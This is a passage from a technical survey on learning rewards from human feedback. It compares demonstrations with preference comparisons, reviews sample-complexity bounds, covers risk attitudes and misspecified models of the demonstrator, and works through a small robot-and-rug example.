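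The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as good as one worth $1. For small amounts this is nearly true. If a person has $1,000 and their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their money, giving up $5 reduces their satisfaction 5.01 times as much as giving up $1. But if they imagine a budget of $10, the ratio rises to 6.6, and the learner would underestimate the larger improvement.

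Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that every labeller cares equally about the improvements overall, so it removes real differences in how much people care along with differences in wealth. The labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, so a price measures one person's judgement at least as much as the quality of a response.

### How many comparisons a score can replace

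Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that learning from direct scores also takes far less data than learning from comparisons. For N problems with K candidate answers each, they estimate that learning requires about NK² log K comparisons or NK scores, leaving aside a term that both share. The number of scores is smaller by a factor of K log K, or about 24 for K = 8.

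The lower bound for comparisons depends on how the learner chooses its pairs. A ranking of K answers contains log₂(K!) bits of information, and a comparison gives at most one bit, so any method needs at least about K log K comparisons per problem. Sorting achieves this. The larger figure in the proof comes from drawing pairs uniformly at random, with repeats, until every pair has appeared. Comparing each pair of adjacent answers in the ranking is enough, since the other comparisons follow by transitivity, but random drawing still takes on the order of K² log K comparisons to cover the adjacent pairs. The numbers for eight answers and error-free judgements are as follows.

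| Method | Judgements needed to rank 8 answers |
|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 |
| Compare by merge sort | At most 17 |
| Compare every pair once | 28 |
| Compare random pairs, with repeats | About 73 on average |

Scores therefore save a factor of about log K over sorting, or roughly 2 here. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that sorting needs only K log K comparisons, but they object that developers usually collect judgements in batches, while sorting has to wait for each judgement before choosing the next pair. That is a fair point, but a batch can include every pair exactly once, which reduces the saving to a factor of 3.5 for eight answers. Finding only the best answer takes just seven comparisons.

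Counting rankings also leaves out the main advantage of scores, which is that they can show how much better one answer is than the next, as even a complete ranking cannot. Whether a score shows this depends on the scorer. In these experiments, a language model with 7 billion parameters scored the answers. When it rescored the same answers, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst of the eight answers to a problem differed by 0.295 on average, so a single score often cannot separate neighbouring answers.

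### When people do not maximise expected utility

Many people violate the independence axiom. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the $5 million gamble. The first choice implies that 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

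Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes such patterns. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight, and distort probabilities. Suppose the person in the room treats a 65% chance as if it were 50%. Their indifference point between B and the gamble on A or C is then 0.65, and a learner that assumes expected utility infers weights of (2, −0.7) instead of (2, −1). If the gap works 60% of the time, the robot would cross the rug, although the true weights favour trying the gap.

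A risk-averse person can still satisfy all four axioms. They may turn down a fair bet for money, for example, because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Standard IRL makes the stronger assumption that the person maximises the expected sum of rewards. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) relaxes this by assuming that the person maximises E[U(R(τ))], where U is an increasing function of the return. If U flattens out as returns grow, the person avoids risk.

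They give the example of someone who can take €50 for certain or gamble on €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have earned €1,000 on the way there, and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. The best action then depends on past rewards as well as the current state, which the usual IRL models cannot represent. If actions have certain outcomes, U does not affect the best behaviour, so one cannot infer the person's attitude to risk from demonstrations in such an environment.

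The extra flexibility creates a new ambiguity. In the room, an indifference point of 1/2 fits a risk-neutral person with weights (2, −1). It fits the weights (4, −3) equally well if U is the square root, because A, B and C then have returns of 4, 1 and 0 and utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by treating the reward as known and learning only U. Even then, demonstrations in one environment can leave several candidates for U that predict different behaviour in other environments. Demonstrations in several environments reduce this problem.

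Other methods drop expected utility altogether. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) uses coherent risk measures, a family of formulas that includes the average over the worst outcomes. In tests on ten people in a driving simulator, with about a minute of training data per person, the method reproduced styles from highly cautious to risk-neutral. It also predicted behaviour better than a model based on expected value, especially when the participant's car was in serious danger. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) build models of choice from behavioural economics into the learner and test them on a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to price changes. Both approaches can fit people whom the standard model misdescribes, but the learner still has to choose the right family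 of risk models.

The robot also has to decide whether a distorted probability is a mistake or part of what the person wants, which it cannot tell from the choices alone. If it is a mistake, the robot should correct for it and try the gap that works 60% of the time. If the person would still prefer certainty after thinking it over, the robot should cross the rug.

The way the learner presents a gamble also matters. Laidlaw and Russell point to evidence that people choose differently when they read about probabilities than when they learn them from experience. They suggest that decisions observed in real life may be more reliable than answers to hypothetical questions. When the learner has to ask, it can rely less on any theory of risk by using the odds the robot will actually face. If the gap works 70% of the time, the person's choice between B and a 70% chance of A shows which option they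 prefer, whether or not they maximise expected utility.

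## How much each query narrows the reward: theory for limited data

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information. A demonstration picks out one trajectory among N, so it can give up to log₂ N bits. That limit is 2 bits in the room with four trajectories, and 40 bits on a grid with four moves at each of twenty steps. By this count, one demonstration on the grid could give as much information as forty comparisons.

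Demonstrations usually fall well short of the limit, because part of their content has nothing to do with the reward. If two routes are equally good, recording the person's choice between them takes one bit, but the learner gains nothing from it. A demonstration also cannot supply more information than the learner lacks. A learner choosing among four equally likely weight vectors, (±2, ±1), can gain at most 2 bits from a demonstration of any length.

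Mistakes further reduce the information each query gives about the reward. For this learner and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, a demonstration removes 0.63 bits of uncertainty on average. A comparison of A and C, which differ only in whether they reach the goal, removes 0.47 bits. A comparison of A and B, which differ only in whether they cross the rug, removes 0.16 bits, because the person answers it less reliably.

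The two comparisons together yield exactly as much as the demonstration. The room offers every combination of reaching the goal and crossing the rug, so the Boltzmann formula splits into two separate choices:

P(A) = σ(2) · σ(1) ≈ 0.88 × 0.73 ≈ 0.64, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A demonstration therefore narrows the reward as much as two comparisons, one about the goal and one about the rug. With k yes-or-no features that could vary freely, it would match k comparisons, one for each feature.

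### Cutting the space of weights without noise

The count changes if the person never makes mistakes. One demonstration of A then leaves a quarter of the weight directions possible, and repeating it adds nothing. The first comparison rules out fewer directions than the demonstration, but three comparisons rule out more. A over B leaves half of the directions, adding A over C leaves a quarter, and adding B over C leaves an eighth. The other three pairs add nothing.

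| Queries | Demonstrations of A | A over B, A over C, B over C | Random pairs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 23% |
| 20 | 25% | 12.5% | 13% |

The order of the questions matters. Preferring A over B and B over C implies preferring A over C, so a learner that skipped the question about A and C would be down to an eighth after two questions. If the learner draws pairs at random, with repeats, comparisons overtake demonstrations only at the fourth query.

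### The crossover in a gridworld

Larian and colleagues also compare demonstrations with preference comparisons, using a small gridworld whose two features are white and grey cells. They assume a linear reward and a person who makes no mistakes, so all feedback reduces to linear inequalities on the weights. They measure the remaining ambiguity as the share of a disc of possible weights that satisfies every inequality. They also study corrections, in which the person improves a trajectory the robot produced, and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway.

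With five random queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations narrow the set most because each one gives more inequalities. In every state along a demonstrated path, the action shown must be at least as good as each alternative, so a path through five states with four actions each gives up to 15 inequalities, although many may be redundant. A query of any other kind gives one.

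Larian and colleagues then varied the budget from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random draws for each setting. A single demonstration left a thin wedge of possible weights, and further demonstrations changed it little. A single comparison left a wide wedge, but after around 15 comparisons it was nearly as thin as with demonstrations. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more ambiguity remaining, because their inequalities kept cutting the set of weights in similar directions.

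With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set of possible rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons must therefore overtake demonstrations at some budget above 20 queries. Larian and colleagues write at one point that this happens as the budget grows, but demonstrations stayed ahead at every budget they measured.

### Why comparisons win in the limit

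Their Proposition 1 states that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible set than unlimited demonstrations. The proof has three steps:

1. A demonstration implies that the best trajectory from some starting state is at least as good as every other trajectory from that state. A comparison could establish each of these inequalities, so any weights that fit all the comparisons also fit all the demonstrations.
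2. Comparisons can also rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best, which demonstrations never do. Some weights fit every demonstration but reverse such a ranking.
3. The comparisons remove those weights, so the set they leave has a smaller volume.

In the room, B and C are the two inferior trajectories in the second step. The weights (1, −2) fit every demonstration of A but rank C above B.

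The second step assumes, as Larian and colleagues state in an appendix, that the demonstrations do not already imply the ranking of the inferior trajectories. Suppose that three paths all reach the goal but cross the rug zero, one and two times. A demonstration of the path that avoids the rug implies w_rug ≤ 0, which also ranks the other two, so comparisons add no information.

The first step has a gap when trajectories tie for best. Suppose the person does not care about the rug, so the true weights are (2, 0). They would demonstrate both A and B, which is only possible if w_rug = 0, so the demonstrations leave a single direction. The proposition defines comparison data to include only strict preferences, which leave a quarter of the directions. Allowing the person to answer "equally good" closes the gap.

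### How far the crossover depends on its assumptions

The reversal depends heavily on there being no noise. If the person in the room is Boltzmann-rational, n demonstrations give exactly as much information as n questions about the goal plus n about the rug, for every n, so neither kind of evidence overtakes the other. Both converge on the true weights, which agrees with the earlier result that unlimited noisy demonstrations and unlimited noisy comparisons both determine the ranking of all policies in an environment.

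Random outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose the person sends the robot towards the gap that works 70% of the time, but the robot gets stuck, so the recorded trajectory is C. A learner that treats C as the person's favourite infers that C is at least as good as A, which rules out the true weights. If the learner instead treats the demonstration as a choice between gambles, it gets information about how much better one trajectory is than another. Error-free comparisons of finished trajectories cannot provide this information, so the first step of the proof fails. Larian and colleagues ran all their experiments with deterministic transitions.

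When the reward is linear in a few features, each answer divides the low-dimensional space of possible weights along a hyperplane. A neural network that computes rewards from images has no such small set of weights, so the volumes measured in a two-feature gridworld give little guidance on how many queries the network would need.

### What a second environment adds

Theorem 1 of Larian and colleagues concerns features that never vary in the environment where the person gives feedback. Suppose a rug lies across the only entrance to the room, so the robot can produce only B and D. These differ by (1, 0), so no feedback of any kind can reveal the rug weight, and the weights (2, −1 + ε) produce the same answers as (2, −1) for every ε. In the original room, however, any ε above 1 makes B better than A.

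The general proof constructs the same kind of example. It takes a feature difference that occurs only in the second environment and subtracts the part that is a linear combination of feature differences in the first. Adding a multiple of the remainder to the true weights changes no answer in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses an answer in the second.

The theorem covers only directions that are missing. Ambiguity can also remain when no direction is missing. In the original room, all six error-free comparisons still leave an eighth of the directions possible. Larian and colleagues computed the feasible sets for 200 random layouts of a 2 by 3 grid, using all the optimal demonstrations in each. The feasible set was a thin wedge in some layouts and a large region in others, although the demonstrations were equally good in all of them.

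They also built HSCOT, a method for choosing environments and then queries. It lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could produce, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities to those already covered. It then picks individual queries in the same way. They compared HSCOT with choosing queries at random under the same budget, on 50 versions of a 6 by 6 gridworld and 50 of a grid with lava. For each type of grid, they held back ten versions for testing and averaged over ten repetitions.

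The table shows how many environments each method used on average.

| Feedback | Gridworld, HSCOT | Gridworld, random | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Rewards learned from HSCOT's queries led to no loss in the held-back versions of the gridworld for all four kinds of feedback, while those learned from random queries led to substantial losses. In the lava grid, losses were close to zero with HSCOT and again larger with random queries. Random comparisons did worse there than random emergency stops, because two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, whereas the stops came just before the robot entered it.

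These results show the value of well-chosen queries more than they show which kind of feedback is better. HSCOT adds queries until it has covered every inequality, so each kind of feedback gets as many queries as it needs. It also assumes that a teacher who knows the true reward chooses the queries. A learner still trying to find the reward cannot predict which inequality an answer will produce.

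### How fast noisy comparisons reduce the error

For a person who makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes, no answer excludes any weights for certain, so theorists bound the error of the fitted weights instead. Let d be the number of features and xᵢ the difference in features between the two trajectories in the i-th pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ satisfy

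√( (1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w) · xᵢ)² ) ≤ c √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where w is the true weight vector and c is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted difference in return, averaged over the pairs that the person compared. To halve the bound, the learner needs four times as many comparisons. With ten times as many features, it needs about ten times as many.

The proof compares the noise in the loss's gradient with the loss's curvature. At the true weights, the gradient is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so its size is about √(d/n). The loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction that the pairs cover. Because the fitted weights minimise the loss, their distance from the true weights is at most the size of that gradient divided by γ, or about √(d/n)/γ.

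The constant γ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the most one-sided answer the assumptions allow. It is about 0.2 if returns differ by at most 1, but about 1/22,000 if they can differ by 10. Long trajectories can have very different returns, so the constant factor in a √(d/n) bound can be very large.

In the room, the estimated rug weight has a calculated standard error of about 0.23 after 100 comparisons of A and B, and 0.11 after 400. Estimating the goal weight as precisely takes more answers, because the person rarely gets the comparison of A and C wrong. After 100 of those comparisons, the goal weight's standard error is 0.31.

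### When the pairs leave something out

The left side of the bound measures the error only over pairs that the person compared. A policy trained on the fitted reward may depend on a difference that those pairs hardly covered. Suppose the person compares A with C 999 times and A with B once. The estimate of the goal weight will be accurate, but even another thousand questions about the goal would not improve the estimate of the rug weight. The person has a 27% chance of answering the single rug question wrong, in which case the fitted rug weight becomes positive and the robot crosses the rug, at a loss of 1.

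Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of comparisons. Their example has four actions with feature vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The last action is therefore the best, with a reward of 0.1. The person compares the first two actions n − 1 times, and the second and third only once. If the answer to that one comparison is wrong, the learner concludes that the first feature is good and picks one of the two worst actions. The expected loss of the plain maximum-likelihood method stays above 0.1 for every n.

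Their remedy is pessimism. The learner keeps every weight vector that is reasonably consistent with the data and scores each policy by its lowest value, relative to a reference option, under any of those vectors. In the room, suppose the data leave a goal weight between 1.8 and 2.2 and a rug weight between −3 and 3. With A as the reference, A scores 0, B scores −3 and C scores −2.2, so the robot takes A, even though the single answer about the rug was wrong.

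Write J(π) for the true expected return of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its pessimistic estimate, both relative to the reference. If the true weights are among those the learner kept, Ĵ never exceeds J. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate and π\* the best policy. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π\*) = J(π\*) − (J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)).

The policy regret is therefore at most the uncertainty about the best policy, even if other policies remain poorly understood. In the example with four actions, the person never saw the best action, but its advantage over the third action equals the advantage of the first over the second, which the person judged n − 1 times. The pessimistic method's loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More generally, Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on the pessimistic method's rate by more than a constant factor over all problems with a given level of coverage.

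Pessimism favours what the data cover, which may not be what the person wants. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common option in the data as the reference, but their guarantee is weak when the best policy differs from it in ways the pairs did not cover. If most of the pairs had contained B, the learner would have used B as the reference, A would have scored −3, and the robot would have crossed the rug.

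For a neural network, the exact method is usually impractical. Zhu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in language model training has a similar effect. Their theory justifies that penalty only loosely, since it assumes the reward is linear in fixed features. For nonlinear rewards, their error bound contains a term that does not vanish however many comparisons the learner collects.

This problem affects demonstrations less. A demonstrator in the room chooses among all four trajectories every time, so every demonstration gives information about both weights, and no one has to select pairs. This advantage requires the learner to know the choice set.

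### The number of trajectories in the bound for demonstrations

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar error bound for maximum entropy IRL, but it is N times as large, where N is the number of possible trajectories from the starting state. The guarantee therefore requires N² times as many demonstrations, or about 10²⁴ times as many on the grid with a trillion action sequences. Taken literally, the bound would require too many demonstrations to be practical on any realistic task.

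The factor comes from the proof. Each demonstration contributes a gradient equal to the difference between its features and the average that the model predicts. Zhu and colleagues rewrite this difference as a weighted sum over pairs of trajectories, collect the roughly N² feature differences in one matrix, and bound the noise by the most that this matrix can stretch any vector, which grows with N. But the gradient is a difference between two feature vectors, so its size cannot exceed the range of the features, however many trajectories there are.

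The case of freely varying features confirms that the factor is avoidable. With ten yes-or-no features, the likelihood splits into ten independent choices, so each demonstration is equivalent to ten comparisons. But those features give 1,024 trajectories, so the bound requires about a million times as many demonstrations as it would without the factor.

Zhu and colleagues say that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve the dependence on N. Their results on rankings of K items also give a reason not to compare methods by their bounds alone. The bound for the full ranking formula has a factor of K⁴ under the square root that the bound for separate pairs lacks, yet the full formula is more accurate when there is a lot of data.

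A large number of trajectories does have a real cost in computing time.

### Answers from the person and samples from the environment

Many theoretical results on IRL count something else entirely. Metelli and colleagues ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole feasible set, so that every reward in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set and the other way round. A sample here is one simulated step: the learner picks a state and an action and observes the next state. With S states, A actions and H steps per task, they show that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as

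(H³ S A / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S),

and that sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

The terms can be explained roughly as follows. A return can add up to H, so an error in a transition probability can cause an error H times as large in a value. To keep the value's error below ε, the learner must estimate the probabilities to within about ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² samples for each state and action. If the probabilities can differ from step to step, there are H times as many to estimate. The added S appears because the feasible set includes rewards that could make any group of next states valuable, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution over next states.

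These main results assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the samples take none of the person's time. When the dynamics are the same at every step, the H³ becomes H², and the lower bound for a grid with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps is about 680,000 samples for an accuracy of 0.1 and 97% confidence. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, 2,000 answers would reveal the entire policy. Metelli and colleagues show that even for an expert who randomises, the feasible set depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not on how often. This holds if the expert randomises only among optimal actions, but for a Boltzmann-rational person the frequencies contain most of the information.

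Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the easier goal of finding a single reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. They prove that the number of observed trajectories must grow at least in proportion to S log S, where S is the number of states. Their proof constructs many problems in which the expert always takes the same action, with the same consequences in every problem. The problems differ only in the consequences of the alternative action, and each needs a different reward. The expert's choices therefore cannot help the learner tell the problems apart, so the bound reflects only the data needed to learn about the environment.

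In practice, a learner may have only a fixed set of recordings and no simulator. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives a method for this case. The recordings show which states some policy visited and which actions the expert would take there. If they rarely include the states a good policy visits, the learner has little data on what happens there, so coverage matters for demonstrations too.

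Their solution is again pessimism. The method aims for a reward estimate that never exceeds the true reward and is nearly correct along the path of a near-optimal policy. By the same chain of inequalities as for comparisons, the best policy under the estimate is then nearly best under the true reward. The number of recordings it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with a coefficient that measures poor coverage. Zhao and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds and conclude that, in this sense, IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

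Learning from comparisons also requires the environment, but at different stages. The learner can fit reward weights to the person's answers without a model of the environment, because the features of both trajectories are known. It still needs the environment to generate the trajectories beforehand and to train a policy afterwards. A full account of the resources used would include these interactions as well as the person's time. Experiments have to measure that time, because a demonstration and a comparison can take very different amounts of it.

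### Why the bounds do not form a ranking

The results count different things and aim at different targets.

| Result | What it counts | What must be accurate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, comparisons | Answers from a person | Differences in return over the compared pairs | d/ε² |
| Zhu and colleagues, demonstrations | Demonstrations | Differences in return over all pairs | N²d/ε², probably far too high |
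| Metelli and colleagues | Simulated steps | Every reward in the feasible set | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |
| Komanduru and Honorio | Observed trajectories | One reward that yields the expert's policy | At least S log S |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recorded episodes | Returns under each feasible reward along a policy's path | Polynomial, worse with poor coverage |

An estimate with a smaller error on one target can have a larger error on another. In the room, the estimate (4, −1) is wrong by 2 in the goal weight, but the robot still takes A, so the regret is zero. The estimate (2, 0.1) is wrong by only 1.1, in the rug weight, but the robot crosses the rug, at a loss of 1. Some implications hold in one direction. Metelli and colleagues show that if every reward is accurate to within ε, the policy regret is at most of order Hε. But low regret does not guarantee that the reward is accurate.

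The choice of target can also determine which kind of evidence is more useful. If the robot will stay in the same room and the person makes no mistakes, one demonstration of A is enough for zero regret, although it leaves a quarter of the weight directions possible. Establishing that A is best takes at least two comparisons, and narrowing the directions further to an eighth does not reduce regret. If the rug will later fill the whole width of the room, a single comparison of B and C is more useful than any number of demonstrations of A.

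## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Suppose the rug lies across the only way through the room, so the person can produce only B, which crosses the rug and reaches the goal, or D, which crosses the rug and never reaches it. They demonstrate B. The learner works from an old floor plan that shows a clear path around the rug, so it treats A and C as options the person turned down.

If the learner starts with the four weight vectors (±2, ±1) equally likely, this demonstration raises the probability of (2, 1), under which crossing the rug is good, from 25% to 64%. The probability of the true weights, (2, −1), falls to 24%. A learner with the right choice set would have given these two vectors 44% each, because a person who has to cross the rug reveals nothing about whether they mind crossing it.

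More data makes the error worse. The demonstrator crosses the rug every time, and each demonstration raises the odds that crossing is good by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. After five demonstrations of B, the robot assigns the true weights a probability below 1%. It will then cross the rug even in a room where it could go around.

### Wrong choice sets

Even when no obstacle limits the demonstrator's choices, a learner can infer the wrong preference if it assumes they noticed options they missed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts because they only noticed the flashy packet. A learner that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap packet will infer that they like flashy packaging.

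Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the learner's choice set relates to the person's, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something the learner thought impossible, because the learner can then tell that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

| Class | Learner's set compared with the person's | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
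|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The regrets come from four 20 by 20 grids with lava, where simulated people gave the best demonstration in their choice set. Each class had 24 randomly drawn pairs of choice sets. Regret is the return lost relative to a robot that knew the person's real choice set, so it can be negative. The median was zero in every class. A few large losses raised the average in B3, where the worst was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2. The B3 average is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6.4 over 24 cases, but the large losses have a clear cause.

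In B3, the person's best available option can be the worst one in the learner's set. Suppose a faulty remote control lets the person stop the robot after it has crossed the rug once or let it cross a second time, but doesn't let them steer it to the goal. They stop it after one crossing, which is D. The learner wrongly assumes that they could also have chosen A, B or C. Because D is the worst of the four, the learner assigns 64% probability to (−2, 1), the exact opposite of the true weights. In B2, the learner's set also contains everything the person rejected, which usually prevents a complete reversal. The error in the room with the old floor plan is an example of B2.

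The regrets in classes A1 and A2 cancel out on average. If the person would give the same demonstration from either of two sets, swapping the learner's set with the person's reverses the sign of the regret, so the average is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. They are equally likely when the sets are drawn at random, but probably not when the sets differ because of a designer's oversights.

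Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. A set that contains everything the person could have done rules out B3, but if it also contains something better that the person could not have done, the result is B2. In a test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person only considered paths that ended at the goal. The robot also allowed for a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person's demonstration went through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

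### How the reward error grows with the model error

With the old floor plan, the learner's model is badly wrong. Under the true weights, it gives crossing the rug a probability of 27%, but the person crosses every time. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, and gives a condition under which a small model error leads to only a small reward error. The paper measures model error by the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for the same reward, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

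Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. The construction starts with a reward far from the one the learner would infer. It uses a hypothetical person who, under that reward, follows the learner's model except in a tiny interval around each demonstrated action, where the probability density is much higher. Narrowing these intervals can make the divergence between the person and the model arbitrarily small. The demonstrated actions are still the person's most likely ones, and the reward error is more than half the largest possible.

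In their example, actions and the reward parameter θ both lie between 0 and 1. A θ near 0 favours low actions and a θ near 1 favours high ones. The person's θ is near 0, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny distance of 1. The learner sees one action at 1 and infers that θ is close to 1.

This is a weak reason for pessimism. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks an action inside it less than one time in a thousand. The demonstrations that mislead the learner have the highest probability density, but the person would hardly ever produce them. Hong and colleagues themselves call the construction adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

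The positive result requires strong log-concavity: as a function of the reward parameters, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards by at least some c > 0. Then, if θ̂ is the inferred parameter vector and D is the average divergence over the states the person visits,

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ 2D / c.

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner picks the θ̂ that minimises the divergence between its model and the person's behaviour. This divergence is D at the true θ and at least zero at θ̂, so moving from θ̂ to θ raises it by at most D. Because of the curvature, the same move raises it by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖².

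We can check the bound with the room example. Suppose the path round the rug is usually clear, but in one demonstration out of ten only B and D are open, and the learner doesn't account for this. The person then crosses the rug 34% of the time instead of 27%, and the learner fits a rug weight of −0.65 instead of −1. In the bound, D is about 0.013 and c is about 0.2, so the squared error should be at most 0.13, and it is actually 0.12. The robot still goes round the rug. If the path were closed in more than about 32% of the demonstrations, the fitted weight would be positive.

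Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less appealing and then more appealing again as a parameter θ rises. Hong and colleagues found this in a grid of only nine cells, where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound D for particular biases. If the person is wrong about the environment's transition probabilities by at most Δ, then D is at most 2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and γ = 0.98, as in their gridworlds, the factor multiplying Δ is 75,000. The bound shows that the error goes to zero as Δ does, but it is far too loose to predict how large the error will be.

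In the experiments, the errors were much smaller. Simulated people in three gridworlds underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards, and the reward error grew more slowly than the model error. The same happened in a lunar lander game, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. Ten real people also played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, and the reward error fell as the learner's model moved step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy.

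That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, and its model of the person moved straight towards the correct model, which nobody could arrange without already having a good one.

### Which errors each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of reward error, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to very different behaviour. They ask instead whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, or ranks all policies in the same order. They work out exactly which errors each of the three standard behavioural models tolerates, given unlimited data in a fixed environment.

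| Learner's model | Best policies still correct if | Ranking of all policies still correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The optimality model assumes that the person's actions are exactly the best ones, so any departure from this changes the answer. The Boltzmann model tolerates much larger departures from its assumptions if we only need the best policy. For example, the distracted person from earlier, who always means to demonstrate A, leads the learner to infer weights of about (2.94, −2.94). A is still the best trajectory under these weights, but B and C now tie, so the ranking is wrong.

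Tolerance for a wrong β also requires the person's β to be the same in every state, although it may depend on their reward. Someone who is careful near the furniture and careless elsewhere can mislead the learner about the ranking of policies, though not about which policy is best.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the environment's dynamics, however small, because the learner cannot identify potential shaping or S′-redistribution from demonstrations. This ambiguity also stops a learned reward from transferring safely to a new environment. If the person discounts at 0.9 and the learner wrongly assumes 0.89, the robot's own discount factor must differ from at least one of these values, and either mismatch breaks the guarantee. A gap of 0.01 is enough because the hidden shaping can be arbitrarily large.

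Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model is safe against small changes in the observed behaviour either. A person who barely cares about the room, with weights of (0.02, −0.01), crosses the rug 49.75% of the time. If the learner's estimate of this rate is half a percentage point too high, it infers that crossing is good. Skalse and Abate note that their proof only shows trouble for rewards close to zero, which a minimum size for the reward would exclude. Such a person would also lose very little from the mistake, at least in their own units.

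These theorems are consistent with the linear bound because the two results make different assumptions about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward within a family the designer has chosen. In the lander game, only the pad's position could vary, which ruled out potential shaping. Skalse and Abate allow any reward at every step. Restricting the reward to a few features therefore protects against small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics, provided the true reward is in the family.

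### Irrational people who reveal more

A person with a bias is not necessarily harder to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biases by altering the equation that a perfect planner uses to compute the value of each state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)).

Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a Boltzmann choice models a demonstrator who makes random mistakes. Distorting the transition probabilities P models optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Lowering the discount factor γ models short-sightedness, and passing the reward r through a curve that weighs losses more heavily than gains models loss aversion.

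They tested eight such biases on 20 random environments with ten states each. The learner knew the person's bias and computed the probability of each of 64 possible rewards. With 30 observed steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person. They picked the best strength for each bias afterwards, so the result shows that a bias can help, but not that a typical one does.

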